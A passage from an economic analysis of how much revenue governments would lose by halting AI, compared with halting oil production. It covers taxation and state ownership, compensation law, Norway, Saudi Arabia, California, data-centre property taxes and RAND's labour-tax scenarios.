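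The indirect loss could be bigger. In one version of the simulation, the owner supplies less AI as taxes cut into its rent, and output falls to about 78% of the untaxed level. Wossnig calls the size of this effect illustrative. The effect also builds up over a long period, so a short halt would do less damage. But if output fell by 22% and the government collected 40% of output, it would lose revenue worth nearly 9% of the original output, more than twice what the levy brought in.

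The simulation also qualifies the mobility hypothesis. Moving most of the servers abroad left the levy's revenue unchanged, because the levy applies to sales in the country. But with the levy and the tax on licence fees both in force, an owner that could easily book its rent elsewhere cut the country's revenue from 7.6% of output to 5.3%.

All of this assumes a large and lasting rent. Wossnig describes that rent as prospective, since the leading AI companies were still losing money when he wrote. He also tests a case in which free, openly published models compete the rent away, leaving nothing to tax. A halt would then cost a government little revenue from AI companies, although the government could still lose tax from the firms that use AI.

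When a country's own residents own the AI companies, as in the United States, the rent stays in the country and the government can tax it through ordinary taxes on wealth and dividends. Such a country has more to lose from stopping AI and more reason to worry that the companies will leave.

*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable* calculates how productive AI would have to be before a government could use AI income to fund a payment to citizens worth 11% of GDP. It assumes that machines can do 42% of tasks and that operating and compliance costs absorb 60% of the gross income. If the government captures 14.5% of the rent, which is roughly the effective US federal corporate tax rate, AI would need to be 5.6 times as productive at those tasks as today's automation. If it captures 33%, 3.2 times is enough. The model includes profit shifting only as a lower rate of capture and doesn't let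 companies relocate.

Further increases in capture help less and less, because the required productivity is inversely proportional to capture raised to the power of 0.66. By the paper's formula, even complete public capture would only reduce the figure to about 1.6. But the revenue a government would lose by halting AI rises in direct proportion to capture. A government capturing 33% of the same AI income would lose 2.3 times as much as one capturing 14.5%. Any government that funded the whole payment this way would lose 11% of GDP a year in a halt, whatever its capture rate.

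### Owning the industry and only taxing it

Suppose an industry earns a profit of 100 a year. If the industry stops, a state that owns all of it loses 100 a year, while a state that taxes private owners at 20% loses only 20. This is the ownership argument that AI is cheaper to stop than oil.

A state that owns the industry can give the order more easily, however, because it can replace managers who refuse and doesn't have to compensate itself. The company's workers and the ministries that spend its dividends will still oppose the order, but the government employs or funds them.

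In the country that only taxes the industry, private owners stand to lose the other 80, and they would have reason to spend much of that on lobbying and lawyers. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal, in *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*, argue that companies exposed to the obsolescing bargain have an incentive to influence host-country politics by whatever means they have.

Foreign owners can also ask their own government for help. The United States investigated several countries' taxes on digital services and threatened tariffs, and Wossnig notes that Canada repealed its tax and India dropped a similar levy. A small country that halted American AI services could expect at least as much pressure, because the companies would lose all of their sales revenue there, while a digital tax takes only a few per cent.

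A government with a minority stake loses dividends as well as tax when the company stops, but it can't order the stop as a shareholder. It has to use its powers as a regulator and face the other owners in court.

### A royalty and a stake compared

A government could take its share of AI income as a royalty on sales or as shares in the companies. If each pays 10 a year indefinitely and the interest rate is 5%, each is worth 200. A three-year stop costs about 27 in present value either way, but when the government sees the loss depends on which form it chose.

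With a royalty, the treasury loses 10 in each year of the stop. If it holds shares instead, the whole loss appears on the day the stop is announced, when the share price should fall by about 14%. If the government announces a permanent stop, the royalty loss is still 10 a year, but the shares lose their entire value at once.

The difference grows when most of a company's expected profit lies in the future. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* supports a tax that AI companies would pay in newly issued shares. It also describes US senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a public trust to hold 50% of the largest AI companies, a stake worth an estimated $7 trillion. If a halt delayed all of those companies' profits by three years and investors discounted future profits at 5%, the stake would lose about $950 billion in value. At 10%, which is closer to the return investors expect from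 risky companies, it would lose about $1.7 trillion. A government collecting a royalty on current sales would lose far less in the year the halt was announced.

A paper loss needn't affect the budget immediately, but if the trust pays out a fixed percentage of its value each year, a 25% fall in its shares cuts the payments by a quarter. The loss would also stand out in any debate about whether to stop AI.

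Shares can fall before the government decides anything. If investors see a 20% chance of a permanent ban that would make the shares worthless, the price should already be about 20% lower. Ruling out a ban could then raise the value of the public's stake by a quarter, which gives a minister responsible for safety an awkward incentive. Selling the shares just before announcing a halt would pass the loss to unsuspecting buyers, so a government that wants to reduce its exposure has to sell early and invest in something else.

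However, broad ownership is an advantage when only a single model is withdrawn. A trust with shares in all the main AI companies would lose money on the company that stopped, but it would recover some of that loss as customers moved to the other companies.

### When the state has to pay compensation

Compensation can wipe out the advantage of not owning the industry. In the example above, the state that taxes at 20% loses 20 a year. If it also had to pay the owners the 80 they lost, the stop would cost it 100, as much as it would cost the state that owns everything. Compensation could be very large. Wossnig values the future rent in his simulation at about 2.2 years of the host country's output, nearly all of it owned by foreigners.

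In the United States, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. If the government seized a data centre, or took over a company's chips to run its own models, it would almost certainly have to pay. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) that this rule covers movable goods as well as land. It had already held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property, so an order to hand over secret model weights might also require payment.

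An order to stop running a model leaves the company with its property, so its claim for compensation is much weaker. Courts usually apply the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), which weighs the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. Owners seldom win such claims. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court denied compensation to a brewer whose buildings had lost most of their value when the state banned alcohol.

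The main exception is for land. Under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the government must compensate the owner if a rule leaves land with no economic use, unless existing law already prohibited the uses it bans. But the Court added that owners of other kinds of property should expect that new regulation might make their property worthless. The exception therefore doesn't cover chips and model weights, and the land under a data centre would still have other uses. A temporary halt is even less likely to require compensation. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

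The US government would therefore probably not have to pay compensation for a general safety order, especially if it had evidence of danger and applied the same rule to every company. It is more likely to owe compensation where it has made a promise. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Court held the government liable for breaking contracts with savings banks when Congress changed the rules the banks relied on. The guarantees that a country gives to attract data centres could likewise make those data centres expensive to stop.

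Foreign companies can also bring claims under investment treaties, often before an international tribunal. These treaties typically forbid expropriation without compensation, including indirect expropriation, where a measure destroys an investment's value but leaves the investor as the legal owner. Many newer treaties make an exception for safety rules. Under the US model treaty of 2012, non-discriminatory measures to protect public welfare count as indirect expropriation only in rare circumstances. In *Methanex v. United States* (2005), a tribunal rejected a Canadian company's claim over California's ban on a petrol additive, but indicated that specific promises to the investor could have changed the result. Broken assurances also helped nuclear operators in Germany win compensation in the national courts.

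A halt would be much easier to challenge if it closed foreign AI services and left domestic ones running, or if the government cited safety but ignored equally dangerous systems. The treaty also protects a company only if it has an investment in the country. A foreign-owned data centre qualifies, but a company that only sells to the country from servers abroad may have no claim. The United States has no bilateral investment treaty with Britain, Germany or France, although American companies can sometimes invest through a subsidiary in a country that does.

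According to Eden, Vernon thought these treaties promised little and that governments could easily breach them. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal take them more seriously, arguing that a treaty solves the investor's problem by limiting what the host government can do later. They also suggest that a few poor countries could sign first and tip all the others into signing, which would leave them all worse off. A government that signed a treaty to attract AI investment might likewise make a later halt more expensive for itself.

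### Revenue that may leave anyway

If an AI industry might move abroad anyway, its future taxes are worth less, so a government gives up less by stopping it. But the halt itself might drive the industry abroad, which could make stopping more expensive.

Suppose an industry pays the treasury 100 at the end of each year. If the industry is certain to stay, that income is worth 2,000 today at an interest rate of 5%, and a three-year stop costs 272. If there is instead a 10% chance each year that the industry leaves for unrelated reasons, the income is worth 600 and the same stop costs 222. But if the stop makes the industry leave for good, the treasury loses all 600.

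On these figures, the mobile industry is cheaper to stop only if the chance that the stop will make it leave is below about 13%. The risk would probably be higher than that for a three-year stop in one country, because the companies' chips would be ageing and their staff would have offers from abroad. The argument that mobile revenue isn't worth protecting is therefore strongest for short stops.

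It also works better for countries that mainly buy AI. Their customers stay in the country, so a foreign provider has a strong reason to return after the halt, and a tax on sales would then raise money again. The permanent loss falls mostly on countries where the AI companies are based.

### Leakage, and stopping together

When one oil state cuts production, the price rises and other producers pump more. If a country cuts a million barrels a day and others add 600,000, the leakage is 60%. The country that cut still has its oil, and its competitors have less left in the ground than they otherwise would, so it owns a larger share of what remains.

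AI leakage doesn't use up anything that competitors will need later. A foreign provider that serves a stopped company's customers for three years has just as much computing to sell in the fourth year. It also has those customers and three years of extra income to spend on better models.

How much activity leaks abroad depends on what the government bans. If it forbids companies to run AI in the country but lets people use foreign services, the treasury loses tax from AI companies and data centres. Firms that use AI can still buy it from foreign suppliers, and a tax on AI sales would still bring in revenue. If the government also bans use, the leakage is slower but may erode more of the tax base. A bank, for example, might move its back office, including the remaining jobs, to a country where AI is legal. A shortage of computing power like that of spring 2026 would slow both kinds of leakage.

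A joint halt removes most of this loss. Imagine two countries that each collect 100 a year from AI, worth 2,000 in present value. If both stop for three years and their industries then recover, each loses 272. If one stops alone and half of its industry never returns, it loses about 1,136, roughly four times as much.

Oil producers can do even better by cutting output together. If they cut it by 10% and the price rises by 30%, their revenue rises by 17%. A complete halt would leave AI companies with nothing to sell at the higher price, so every treasury would lose revenue. A joint limit on computing power would be closer to an oil quota, because the computing still in use could earn a higher rent.

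A country is also more tempted to stay out of an AI halt than to exceed an oil quota. In the two-country example, a country that keeps its AI running while the other stops could gain as much as 1,136 if it taxes the new business at the same rate. An oil producer that exceeds its quota, by contrast, uses up oil it could have sold later.

Tax cooperation would help with only part of this problem. Carnegie Endowment's *The Contribution of Wealth* (2024) argues that no country can tax mobile wealth properly without agreements on sharing information, allocating profits and setting a minimum tax. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes a higher global minimum for the most profitable companies. Such a minimum would make it harder for a country to attract AI companies with low taxes. But a country could still attract them by letting them operate, because a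 company that earns nothing at home during a halt would be willing to pay the minimum tax elsewhere.

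## What governments now collect from oil and from AI

Norway's national budget has a separate line for petroleum revenue. Governments seldom report AI revenue separately, because they collect most of it through taxes that other companies and employees also pay. Comparing the two therefore requires estimating how revenue from each of these taxes would change if AI services stopped.

### How Norway collects its share

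Oil companies in Norway pay the ordinary company tax of 22%, then a special tax of 71.8% on what remains. Together, these taxes take 78% of each extra krone of profit, according to Norwegian Petroleum's *The government's revenues* (2025). The state also directly owns part of many oil and gas fields, paying its share of their costs and keeping its share of the income. Petoro, the state company that manages these holdings, says they cover about 30% of the country's reserves. The state also owns 67% of Equinor, a publicly traded oil company.

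Suppose the earlier barrel, with its $50 of rent, comes from a field owned 30% by the state and 70% by Equinor. The state gets $15 from its own share and $27.30 in tax on Equinor's $35. Equinor has $7.70 left, and two-thirds of that belongs to the state as a shareholder. The state ends up with about $47 of the $50, or 95%. If a foreign company owned the other 70%, the state would still get $42.30, or 85%.

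Even in Norway, most of the state's petroleum revenue comes from taxing companies. Norwegian Petroleum estimates the state's 2025 net cash flow from the industry at 656 billion kroner, including 373 billion from tax on profits, 239 billion from direct ownership of fields and 35 billion from Equinor's dividend. Fees and environmental taxes make up the rest. This weakens the ownership argument slightly, since a government can have almost as much at stake in an industry it taxes at 78% as in one it owns. AI differs because no government taxes it at anything like that rate.

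The Norwegian Ministry of Finance estimates in *Fiscal policy in 2026* that petroleum brought in 695 billion kroner in 2025, about 30% of Norway's total revenue of 2,280 billion. The ministry expected a drop to 557 billion in 2026, but then the Iran war pushed up energy prices while Gulf producers were shut in. In May the government raised its forecast to 721 billion kroner, or about $79 billion, as Thorsson (2026) reports in *Norway raises oil, gas revenue forecast to $78 billion for 2026*. Revenue from the tax on oil companies' profits rises quickly with prices. The Norwegian Tax Administration's *Instalment Tax 2026* puts it at about 417 billion kroner for 2026, up from 343 billion for 2025.

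### A year without oil money

Norway puts its net petroleum income into a sovereign wealth fund, the Government Pension Fund Global, and draws on the fund for its budget. For 2026, the finance ministry originally planned to spend 579 billion kroner from the fund, after adjusting for one-off effects. It expected the fund to earn 461 billion in interest and dividends. If Norway had produced no oil or gas that year, it could have covered the difference by selling about 118 billion kroner of the fund's investments, less than 1% of the fund's value.

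The fund also would not have received the 521 billion kroner of net cash flow then forecast for 2026. Norway's fiscal rule allows it to spend about 3% of the fund a year on average, so losing 521 billion would lower allowed spending by about 16 billion a year, or under 1% of the 2026 budget. The actual loss would be somewhat larger because oil workers and suppliers pay taxes too, but Norway could also sell some of the oil later.

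Saudi Arabia has much less room to cut oil production. Its finance ministry recorded about 757 billion riyals of oil revenue in 2024, which was 60% of the total of 1,259 billion. Drago and Laine give a higher share, 75%. Most of the oil revenue comes from Saudi Aramco, which pays royalties, tax and dividends and belongs almost entirely to the state and its sovereign fund. The government still ran a deficit of about 116 billion riyals that year. Without oil revenue, it would have had to borrow or withdraw from savings to pay for more than 60% of its spending. Iraq relies on oil for around 90% of government revenue and has far smaller savings.

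Whether a government can afford to halt oil production for a year therefore depends on its savings as well as on oil's share of its revenue. The same would apply to a government that relied on revenue from AI and had savings in other assets.

### Private oil in the United States

The United States is the main exception to government ownership of oil. Much of the oil under private land belongs to the landowner, and private companies pump it. Texas taxes the oil at 4.6% of its value, or $3.68 on the $80 barrel.

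Suppose the landowner also receives a royalty of 20%, or $16. After costs of $30, the oil company has about $30 left and pays 21% of it, or $6.37, in federal corporate tax. The state and federal governments together collect about $10, plus the landowner's income tax on the royalty. If that tax is 30%, the total is about $15, or 30% of the rent. Norway would collect almost three times as much from the same barrel.

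Cutting oil production on private land in Texas would resemble halting AI in that private owners would bear most of the loss. The federal government would lose more from cuts on federal land and offshore, where it collects the royalty.

### Federal tax on AI companies' profits

The most obvious way for a government to collect money from AI is to tax the profits of the companies that sell it. In the United States, this raises less than the industry's size might suggest. Federal corporate tax receipts fell from about $530 billion in the 2024 fiscal year to about $450 billion in 2025, even though company profits rose. The 2025 total was around 9% of federal revenue and covers every industry, and official figures don't show AI's share separately. Much of that share comes from chip makers and from cloud companies with other businesses because, as Wossnig notes, the leading AI developers have been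 losing money.

One reason for the fall is a tax law Congress passed in 2025, which lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment and domestic research immediately. A company that spends heavily on data centres can therefore report large profits to shareholders and much smaller ones to the tax authorities.

Suppose a cloud company buys AI chips for $60 billion. Its tax falls by $2.1 billion in the first year if it deducts the cost evenly over six years, or by $12.6 billion if it deducts everything immediately. If $36 billion of the price is profit for the chip maker, the chip maker owes about $7.6 billion in tax on the sale. From the two companies together, the federal government gains about $5.5 billion that year with the six-year deduction but loses about $5 billion with the immediate one.

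If a halt led the cloud company to cancel this purchase, federal revenue would therefore rise by $5 billion in the first year. The government would lose revenue later, when the chips would have been earning taxable income.

If a halt comes after the chips are in place, immediate deductions have the opposite effect and increase the tax lost that year. The AI company in the earlier example took in 100 a year, and a one-year stop cost the treasury 8 in tax that year and 12 in later years. If the company had already deducted all its chips, it would have paid tax on the full 100, so the treasury would lose the whole 20 in the year of the stop. A government that encourages a building boom with generous deductions and stops AI soon afterwards therefore collects less tax during the boom and then loses the full tax on AI income in the year of the stop.

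State corporate tax revenue from AI companies is also uncertain. In California, a company with enough tax credits can cut its bill to $800, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026). In May 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed a permanent limit on these credits, which his administration expected to raise $1.7 billion in 2027–28. If a large AI company could already cancel most of its state tax with credits, stopping AI would cost California little corporate tax revenue.

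### California's tax on stock pay and investment gains

California is more exposed to AI through its employees and investors. Many technology companies pay staff partly in shares, which the state taxes as income when employees receive them. Tax on stock pay made up about 10% of California's income tax withholding in 2025. Withholding is the tax employers deduct from pay during the year, so this figure leaves out most of the tax investors pay when they sell shares at a profit.

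This revenue depends strongly on share prices. Suppose an engineer receives 1,000 shares worth $200 each and pays state tax at 10%. California gets $20,000. An investor taxed at the same rate who bought 1,000 shares at $100 and sells them at $200 pays $10,000 on a gain of $100,000. If the price had been $120, the engineer would have paid $12,000 and the investor $2,000. A 40% fall in the share price therefore cuts the tax on the engineer's pay by 40% and the tax on the investor's gain by 80%. If the investor waits for a better price, the state collects no tax on the gain that year.

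None of these taxes depends directly on the company's profit. A company's share price can rise while it loses money, and its employees then pay a lot of tax. If investors lose confidence, tax revenue falls even though the company's AI service runs as before.

In its May report, the Legislative Analyst's Office, the California legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser, said that the state's income tax revenue had grown by nearly 50% in the last three years and its total tax revenue by more than 30%. In November, in *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026), the office linked the growth in income tax to investment gains and stock pay among high earners. It also reported that the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, had risen more than 150% since late 2022.

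### What a market crash would cost California

After the stock market fell in 2022, income tax revenue over two fiscal years came in $65 billion below what the budget had assumed, according to the May report. The office calls that downturn mild by historical standards and considers the dot-com crash of the early 2000s a better comparison for today's market. It estimates that a repeat of that crash could cause a $100 billion shortfall, about 40% of a year's revenue in the General Fund, the state's main budget account. The shortfall would probably be spread over several years.

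The November report covers the annual deficit instead. If the market cools gradually, the office expects a deficit of $2 billion in 2027–28 and more than $15 billion a year after that. If it peaks at the end of 2026 and crashes during 2027, the deficits exceed $30 billion a year. CalMatters' *Becerra faces a $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* gives a figure of $35 billion for 2028–29.

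About half of the deficit in the crash scenario would exist without a crash. The crash adds roughly $15 billion to $20 billion a year to the deficit, or 6% to 8% of General Fund revenue. The fall from today's revenue would be larger, because the office set its main forecast below what recent tax collections suggest, to allow for the risk of a downturn.

The whole loss would not fall directly on the state budget, because California's constitution reserves part of any extra revenue for schools and savings. CalMatters reports that analysts expect the AI boom to bring in $11 billion more than the state assumed in June, but that about $4 billion has to go to schools and community colleges and $9 billion to reserves. When revenue falls, the required school funding can fall too, which reduces the state's deficit by passing some of the loss on to schools.

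California can't cover the rest from savings for long. Under Newsom's May proposals, the state would have ended the 2026–27 fiscal year with general reserves of nearly $20 billion, enough for about a month of General Fund spending. By comparison, Norway's fund is worth more than nine years of its government's spending. California also has nearly $30 billion of debt from covering earlier deficits. In November 2026, voters approved a measure that lets the state save up to 20% of its general tax revenue, twice the previous limit, but the measure doesn't provide the money to save.

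A market fall is harder to manage because it happens quickly. Markets can fall within hours or days, while the state plans its budget around 18 months ahead, the office's analyst Ann Hollingshead told Jefferson Public Radio in *California’s budget outlook has improved, but state remains vulnerable to market downturn* (2026). An unexpected order to withdraw AI would create the same problem.

The office may be wrong about when the boom will end. A year earlier, *The 2026-27 Budget* (2025) had warned that it wasn't safe to assume AI enthusiasm would last, yet revenue kept growing. H.D. Palmer of the state finance department told the Los Angeles Times in *State analyst warns of devastating budget deficits in California* (2026) that revenue was still surging and that the June budget was balanced for two years. But the size of California's exposure doesn't depend on when a crash comes.

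A general shutdown of AI could cost California more than the crash scenario, because share prices would probably fall sharply and the state would also lose income tax from AI workers who lost their jobs. The crash scenario is a useful minimum for the cost of a shutdown that investors expect to last. A short stop, or the withdrawal of a single model, might barely affect share prices.

### Data centres pay the county but not always the state

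Loudoun County in Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres. It taxes the computers inside them as business property, and the industry provides roughly a third of the county's revenue. Many of these computers run websites, store files or do other work unrelated to AI, so a halt to AI would threaten only part of this revenue.

The tax applies to a computer whether or not it is running, so it is much steadier than a tax on AI sales, at least at first. Suppose a county values new equipment at 50% of its purchase price, lowers this by ten percentage points a year, and keeps it at 10% from the fifth year on. If data-centre owners replace a fifth of their equipment every year, the county's valuation averages 30% of the purchase price.

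If a three-year halt stops all replacement but the old equipment stays, the average falls to 22% in the first year, 16% in the second and 12% in the third, and the county collects 73%, 53% and 40% of its normal revenue. Over the three years it loses about 1.3 years' worth of tax, whereas a government that taxed AI sales would lose all three years' worth. When the halt ends, the owners might replace most of the old equipment at once, and the county would collect more than usual for a while. But if the owners ship their chips abroad during the halt, the county loses the tax on them immediately.

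States often give up a different tax to attract the same data centres. Virginia and Ohio exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, which costs each state more than $1.5 billion a year. At a 6% rate, $1.5 billion in tax corresponds to $25 billion of equipment.

If a halt ended those purchases, the states would lose no sales tax, because the purchases are exempt. They would not gain $1.5 billion either, because that is the tax they would have collected without the exemption, and there would be no purchases left to tax. Repealing the exemption while AI kept running would raise some money, but probably less than $1.5 billion, since some companies would build elsewhere.

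A halt would therefore force Loudoun County, Virginia, to replace the funding for a large part of its budget or cut services, while the state would lose little from this tax. The governor would find it easier to support a halt than the county board would.

California's revenue may come to depend more on software sales. Newsom's May budget also proposed applying sales tax to standard software that customers download or use online, starting in 2027. His administration expected this to raise $900 million for the state and $1.1 billion for local governments in 2027–28. If the tax covered subscriptions to AI services, it would work somewhat like the token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose. Revenue would fall if customers could no longer buy those services, but a drop in share prices alone would barely affect it.

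### The US government's stakes and its share of chip sales

The US government has also begun to take shares in technology companies, though the amounts are small compared with its budget. In August 2025 it acquired about 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had already promised the company in grants. Intel had suspended its dividend the year before, so the stake brought in no regular income. Intel earns most of its money from processors for ordinary computers and servers. A halt to AI might reduce the value of the government's shares, but it would not create a gap in that year's budget.

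Revenue from chip exports is closer to an oil royalty. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China. The legal basis was doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Later that month, Nvidia said the government had not yet published a rule requiring the payment. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, in return for 25%.

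In January 2026 the government found another way to collect the money, a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States. Chips that American data centres will use are exempt. Chips made in Taiwan can pass through the United States on their way to China, so the government can tax them when they arrive. If $10 billion worth of chips took this route in a year, the tariff would raise $2.5 billion, or about 0.05% of federal revenue. Sales also depend on the Chinese authorities, who have discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips.

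Halting AI services in the United States would not directly reduce this revenue, because the customers are in China, but a worldwide halt would end it. Banning the exports for security reasons would also end it, so the payments give the government a small financial reason not to impose a ban.

Larger stakes are only proposals so far. OpenAI suggested a 5% government stake in July 2026, and a stake in Nvidia was under discussion in November. A 5% stake is worth $50 billion for every $1 trillion of a company's value. That is about 1% of one year's federal revenue, and the government would receive it only once, by selling the shares. If the government kept the shares and the company paid a 2% dividend, the stake would bring in $1 billion a year. Even several such stakes would not make the United States a rentier state, but their value could fall on the day a halt was announced, as the section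 on ownership explained.

### States that own AI companies in other countries

The Gulf states are the clearest exception to private ownership of AI. MGX, an investment company that Abu Dhabi set up in 2024, has bought shares in OpenAI and xAI. Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns Humain, which develops AI models and data centres.

Saudi Arabia could order Humain to stop, much as it can order Aramco to cut production, and the state would bear most of the loss. Abu Dhabi has invested in OpenAI but has no such power over it. If the United States halted OpenAI's services, Abu Dhabi would bear part of the loss, and American officials would have little reason to take that into account.

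Norway is in a similar position on a much larger scale, because its fund holds shares in thousands of companies, including the big American technology firms. The Norwegian government (2026) says in its revised budget that the state is now far more exposed to the stock market than to the oil price. The finance ministry reports that the fund's value fell from above 20,000 billion kroner in February 2025 to just under 18,000 billion in April. The drop equalled about three years of net cash flow from oil and gas, though the fund recovered over the summer.

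If a halt to AI in the United States lowered the fund's value by 10%, Norway would be about 2,050 billion kroner poorer. Under the 3% rule, it could then spend about 62 billion less each year for as long as the loss lasted. The year without oil or gas production described earlier would reduce spending by 16 billion a year. Norway could therefore lose more from an American halt to AI than from stopping its own oil and gas production for a year. The rule would let the government spread a large change over several years, which would give it time to adjust. But the budget relies increasingly on the fund, and the government plans to spend 608 billion kroner of oil money in 2027, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026).

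### The existing revenue compared

The table covers only arrangements that already exist. The last column assumes that oil production stops in the first two rows and AI services stop in the others.

| Government | Who pays | Channel | Share of the budget | Effect of a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Oil companies, and fields the state part-owns | 78% tax, direct ownership, Equinor dividend | About 30% of revenue (2025) | The fund grows more slowly, but spending changes little at first |
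| Saudi Arabia | Mainly Saudi Aramco | Royalties, tax and dividends | About 60% of revenue (2024) | A large gap in the budget immediately |
| California | Technology employees and investors | Income tax on stock pay and investment gains | Stock pay is about 10% of income tax withholding; a crash would cost 6–8% of General Fund revenue a year | Revenue falls with share prices, possibly before services stop |
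| United States | Companies in every industry | Corporate income tax | About 9% of revenue, of which AI is an unreported part | Could rise at first if companies cancel chip purchases, then falls |
| United States | Importers of certain advanced chips | 25% tariff, including on chips bound for China | About 0.05% of revenue for every $10 billion of chips | Little change unless China's purchases also stop |
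| United States | Intel | Shares, about 10% of the company | No regular income | The shares may lose value |
| Loudoun County | Data-centre owners | Property tax on computers | Roughly a third of revenue, including non-AI computing | Falls over several years as equipment ages |
| Virginia and Ohio | Data-centre owners | Sales tax on equipment | None; each state forgoes over $1.5 billion a year | No loss from this tax |
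| Gulf states | State-owned AI investors | Shares in AI companies | Mostly changes in value outside the annual budget | The investments lose value |

The AI percentages can't be added together, because they belong to different governments and some cover much more than AI. Still, apart from Loudoun, none of these governments depends on AI nearly as much as Saudi Arabia depends on oil.

### When share prices fall first

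If AI shares crash while the services keep running, California loses most of its revenue from the boom before anyone orders a shutdown. Suppose a shutdown at the peak of the boom would cost the state $25 billion a year, and the crash alone costs it $18 billion a year. A shutdown after the crash would then cost only another $7 billion a year. A government that has already lost the money has less reason to protect the industry, although it may hesitate to order anything that could delay a recovery.

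A temporary stop also merely delays some of the tax that depends on share prices. If the engineer receives her 1,000 shares during a halt, when they are worth $120 each, she pays $12,000 in state tax instead of $20,000. If she keeps them until the price returns to $200 after the halt and then sells, she has a gain of $80,000 and pays another $8,000, because California taxes investment gains at the same rates as wages. The state still collects the full $20,000, but $8,000 of it arrives later.

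This revenue is more like oil in the ground than an unused hour of computing, but it is less secure than oil because many employees sell their shares as soon as they receive them. The later gain then goes to the buyer, who may live in another state or be a pension fund that pays no income tax. The engineer could also move to Texas before selling, and California would lose the $8,000.

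## Projected budgets if AI replaces taxed work

A country that closes its oil fields can still import oil, so its airlines and factories keep running and paying tax, though a higher oil price may reduce their profits. If a government withdraws AI from the whole economy, its own companies can no longer use it, so the government also loses the tax on whatever AI added to their profits.

AI does work that taxed employees used to do. If companies rehire people after AI is stopped, the government collects income and payroll tax from them again. Cutting oil production would recover little tax this way, since few companies can replace oil with employees.

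The main projections estimate how tax revenue changes as AI spreads. They don't model what happens when AI is removed, so applying them to a halt means assuming that it would reverse those changes.

### The tax on one job

Suppose an American company pays an employee $100,000. The company and the employee each owe 7.65% in payroll tax, and the employee owes another 15% in income tax, so the government collects $30,300. The employee costs the company $107,650 in total.

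The company then buys an AI service that does the same work for $20,000. Its profit rises by $87,650, and at the 21% corporate rate it pays about $18,400 more tax. If half of the AI company's $20,000 is profit, the AI company pays another $2,100 in tax. The government now collects $20,500 on the work. It is $9,800 worse off if the employee stays unemployed, but $20,500 better off if the employee finds another job at the same pay.

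If the company's rivals also use AI, competition may force it to cut its prices until the extra profit disappears, along with most of the $18,400 in tax. Customers then have more to spend on other things, and some of that money will reach the treasury through other taxes.

Withdrawing the AI reverses the calculation only if the company rehires. It probably will for work it used to pay people to do. But a company that uses AI to answer every customer's email within a minute may never have paid people to do that, and it won't start when the AI stops. The treasury then loses the tax on the AI service and collects no wage tax to replace it.

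### RAND's four scenarios

RAND, an American research institute, applied similar reasoning to the federal budget in its November 2026 brief *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* Taxes on labour generate about two-thirds of federal revenue. The top 10% of earners pay 76% of federal income tax, roughly a third of all federal revenue. They include the lawyers, analysts and software developers whose work AI may take over first. RAND estimates that AI could displace 10 to 15% of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years.

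RAND simulated a 10% shock to employment. The scenarios vary in whether displaced workers find comparable jobs or none, and in whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or compete until the price falls to cost. In every scenario, the companies that use AI face competition in their own markets. RAND calls the results extreme end points, so they show a range of outcomes rather than a forecast.

The table shows the change in revenue as a percentage of GDP. The totals come from Freedom Bunker's *Robo-cession* (2026), an article about the brief.

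| AI prices | Displaced workers | Labour taxes | Business taxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | Find new jobs | +0.2 | +0.8 | +1.0 |
| Monopoly | Find none | −1.5 | +0.2 | −1.3 |
| At cost | Find new jobs | +1.6 | −0.9 | +0.7 |
| At cost | Find none | +0.5 | −2.1 | −1.6 |

RAND reports the −1.5% and +0.2% of GDP that make up the loss of 1.3%. The other labour figures are the total minus business taxes. Under existing law, the two kinds of tax raise 16.8% of GDP. With federal receipts now at about $5.4 trillion a year, a gain of 1.0% of GDP is worth roughly $320 billion, and a loss of 1.3% roughly $420 billion.

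Labour taxes rise as a share of GDP when AI is cheap and the people it displaces find no work. Freedom Bunker suggests that this seemingly odd result comes from falling prices, which shrink GDP in dollars and so make the same tax payments a larger share of it. If so, the loss in dollars is worse than the −1.6 figure indicates.

### RAND's scenarios in reverse

RAND models workers losing their jobs to AI but not a government withdrawing the AI afterwards, so any claim about how withdrawal would affect the budget is an inference from its results.

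If AI companies charge monopoly prices and displaced workers find new jobs, AI raises government revenue by 1.0% of GDP, and a withdrawal forgoes that gain. The displaced workers are already employed and paying tax, so a company that loses its AI has to hire someone away from another employer. Total wages change little, but the government loses the tax on the AI companies' monopoly profits.

If displaced workers find no new jobs, AI lowers government revenue by 1.3% of GDP. If AI is then withdrawn and companies rehire everyone at their old pay, the government regains 1.5% of GDP in labour taxes and loses the extra 0.2% in business taxes. It also saves on unemployment insurance and other benefits, which the table leaves out. The net fiscal cost of stopping AI is negative in this case.

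If AI is cheap and displaced workers find no jobs, a full reversal would raise revenue by 1.6% of GDP, but the gain would come from business taxes rather than taxes on wages. It depends on prices and profits rising again as companies go back to paying human managers, accountants and lawyers. That makes it much less certain than a gain from taxing the wages of rehired workers.

Stopping AI would cost a government more if AI does little damage to the tax base. *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that displaced workers are unlikely to leave the labour market permanently. If they don't, stopping AI would restore few lost wages.

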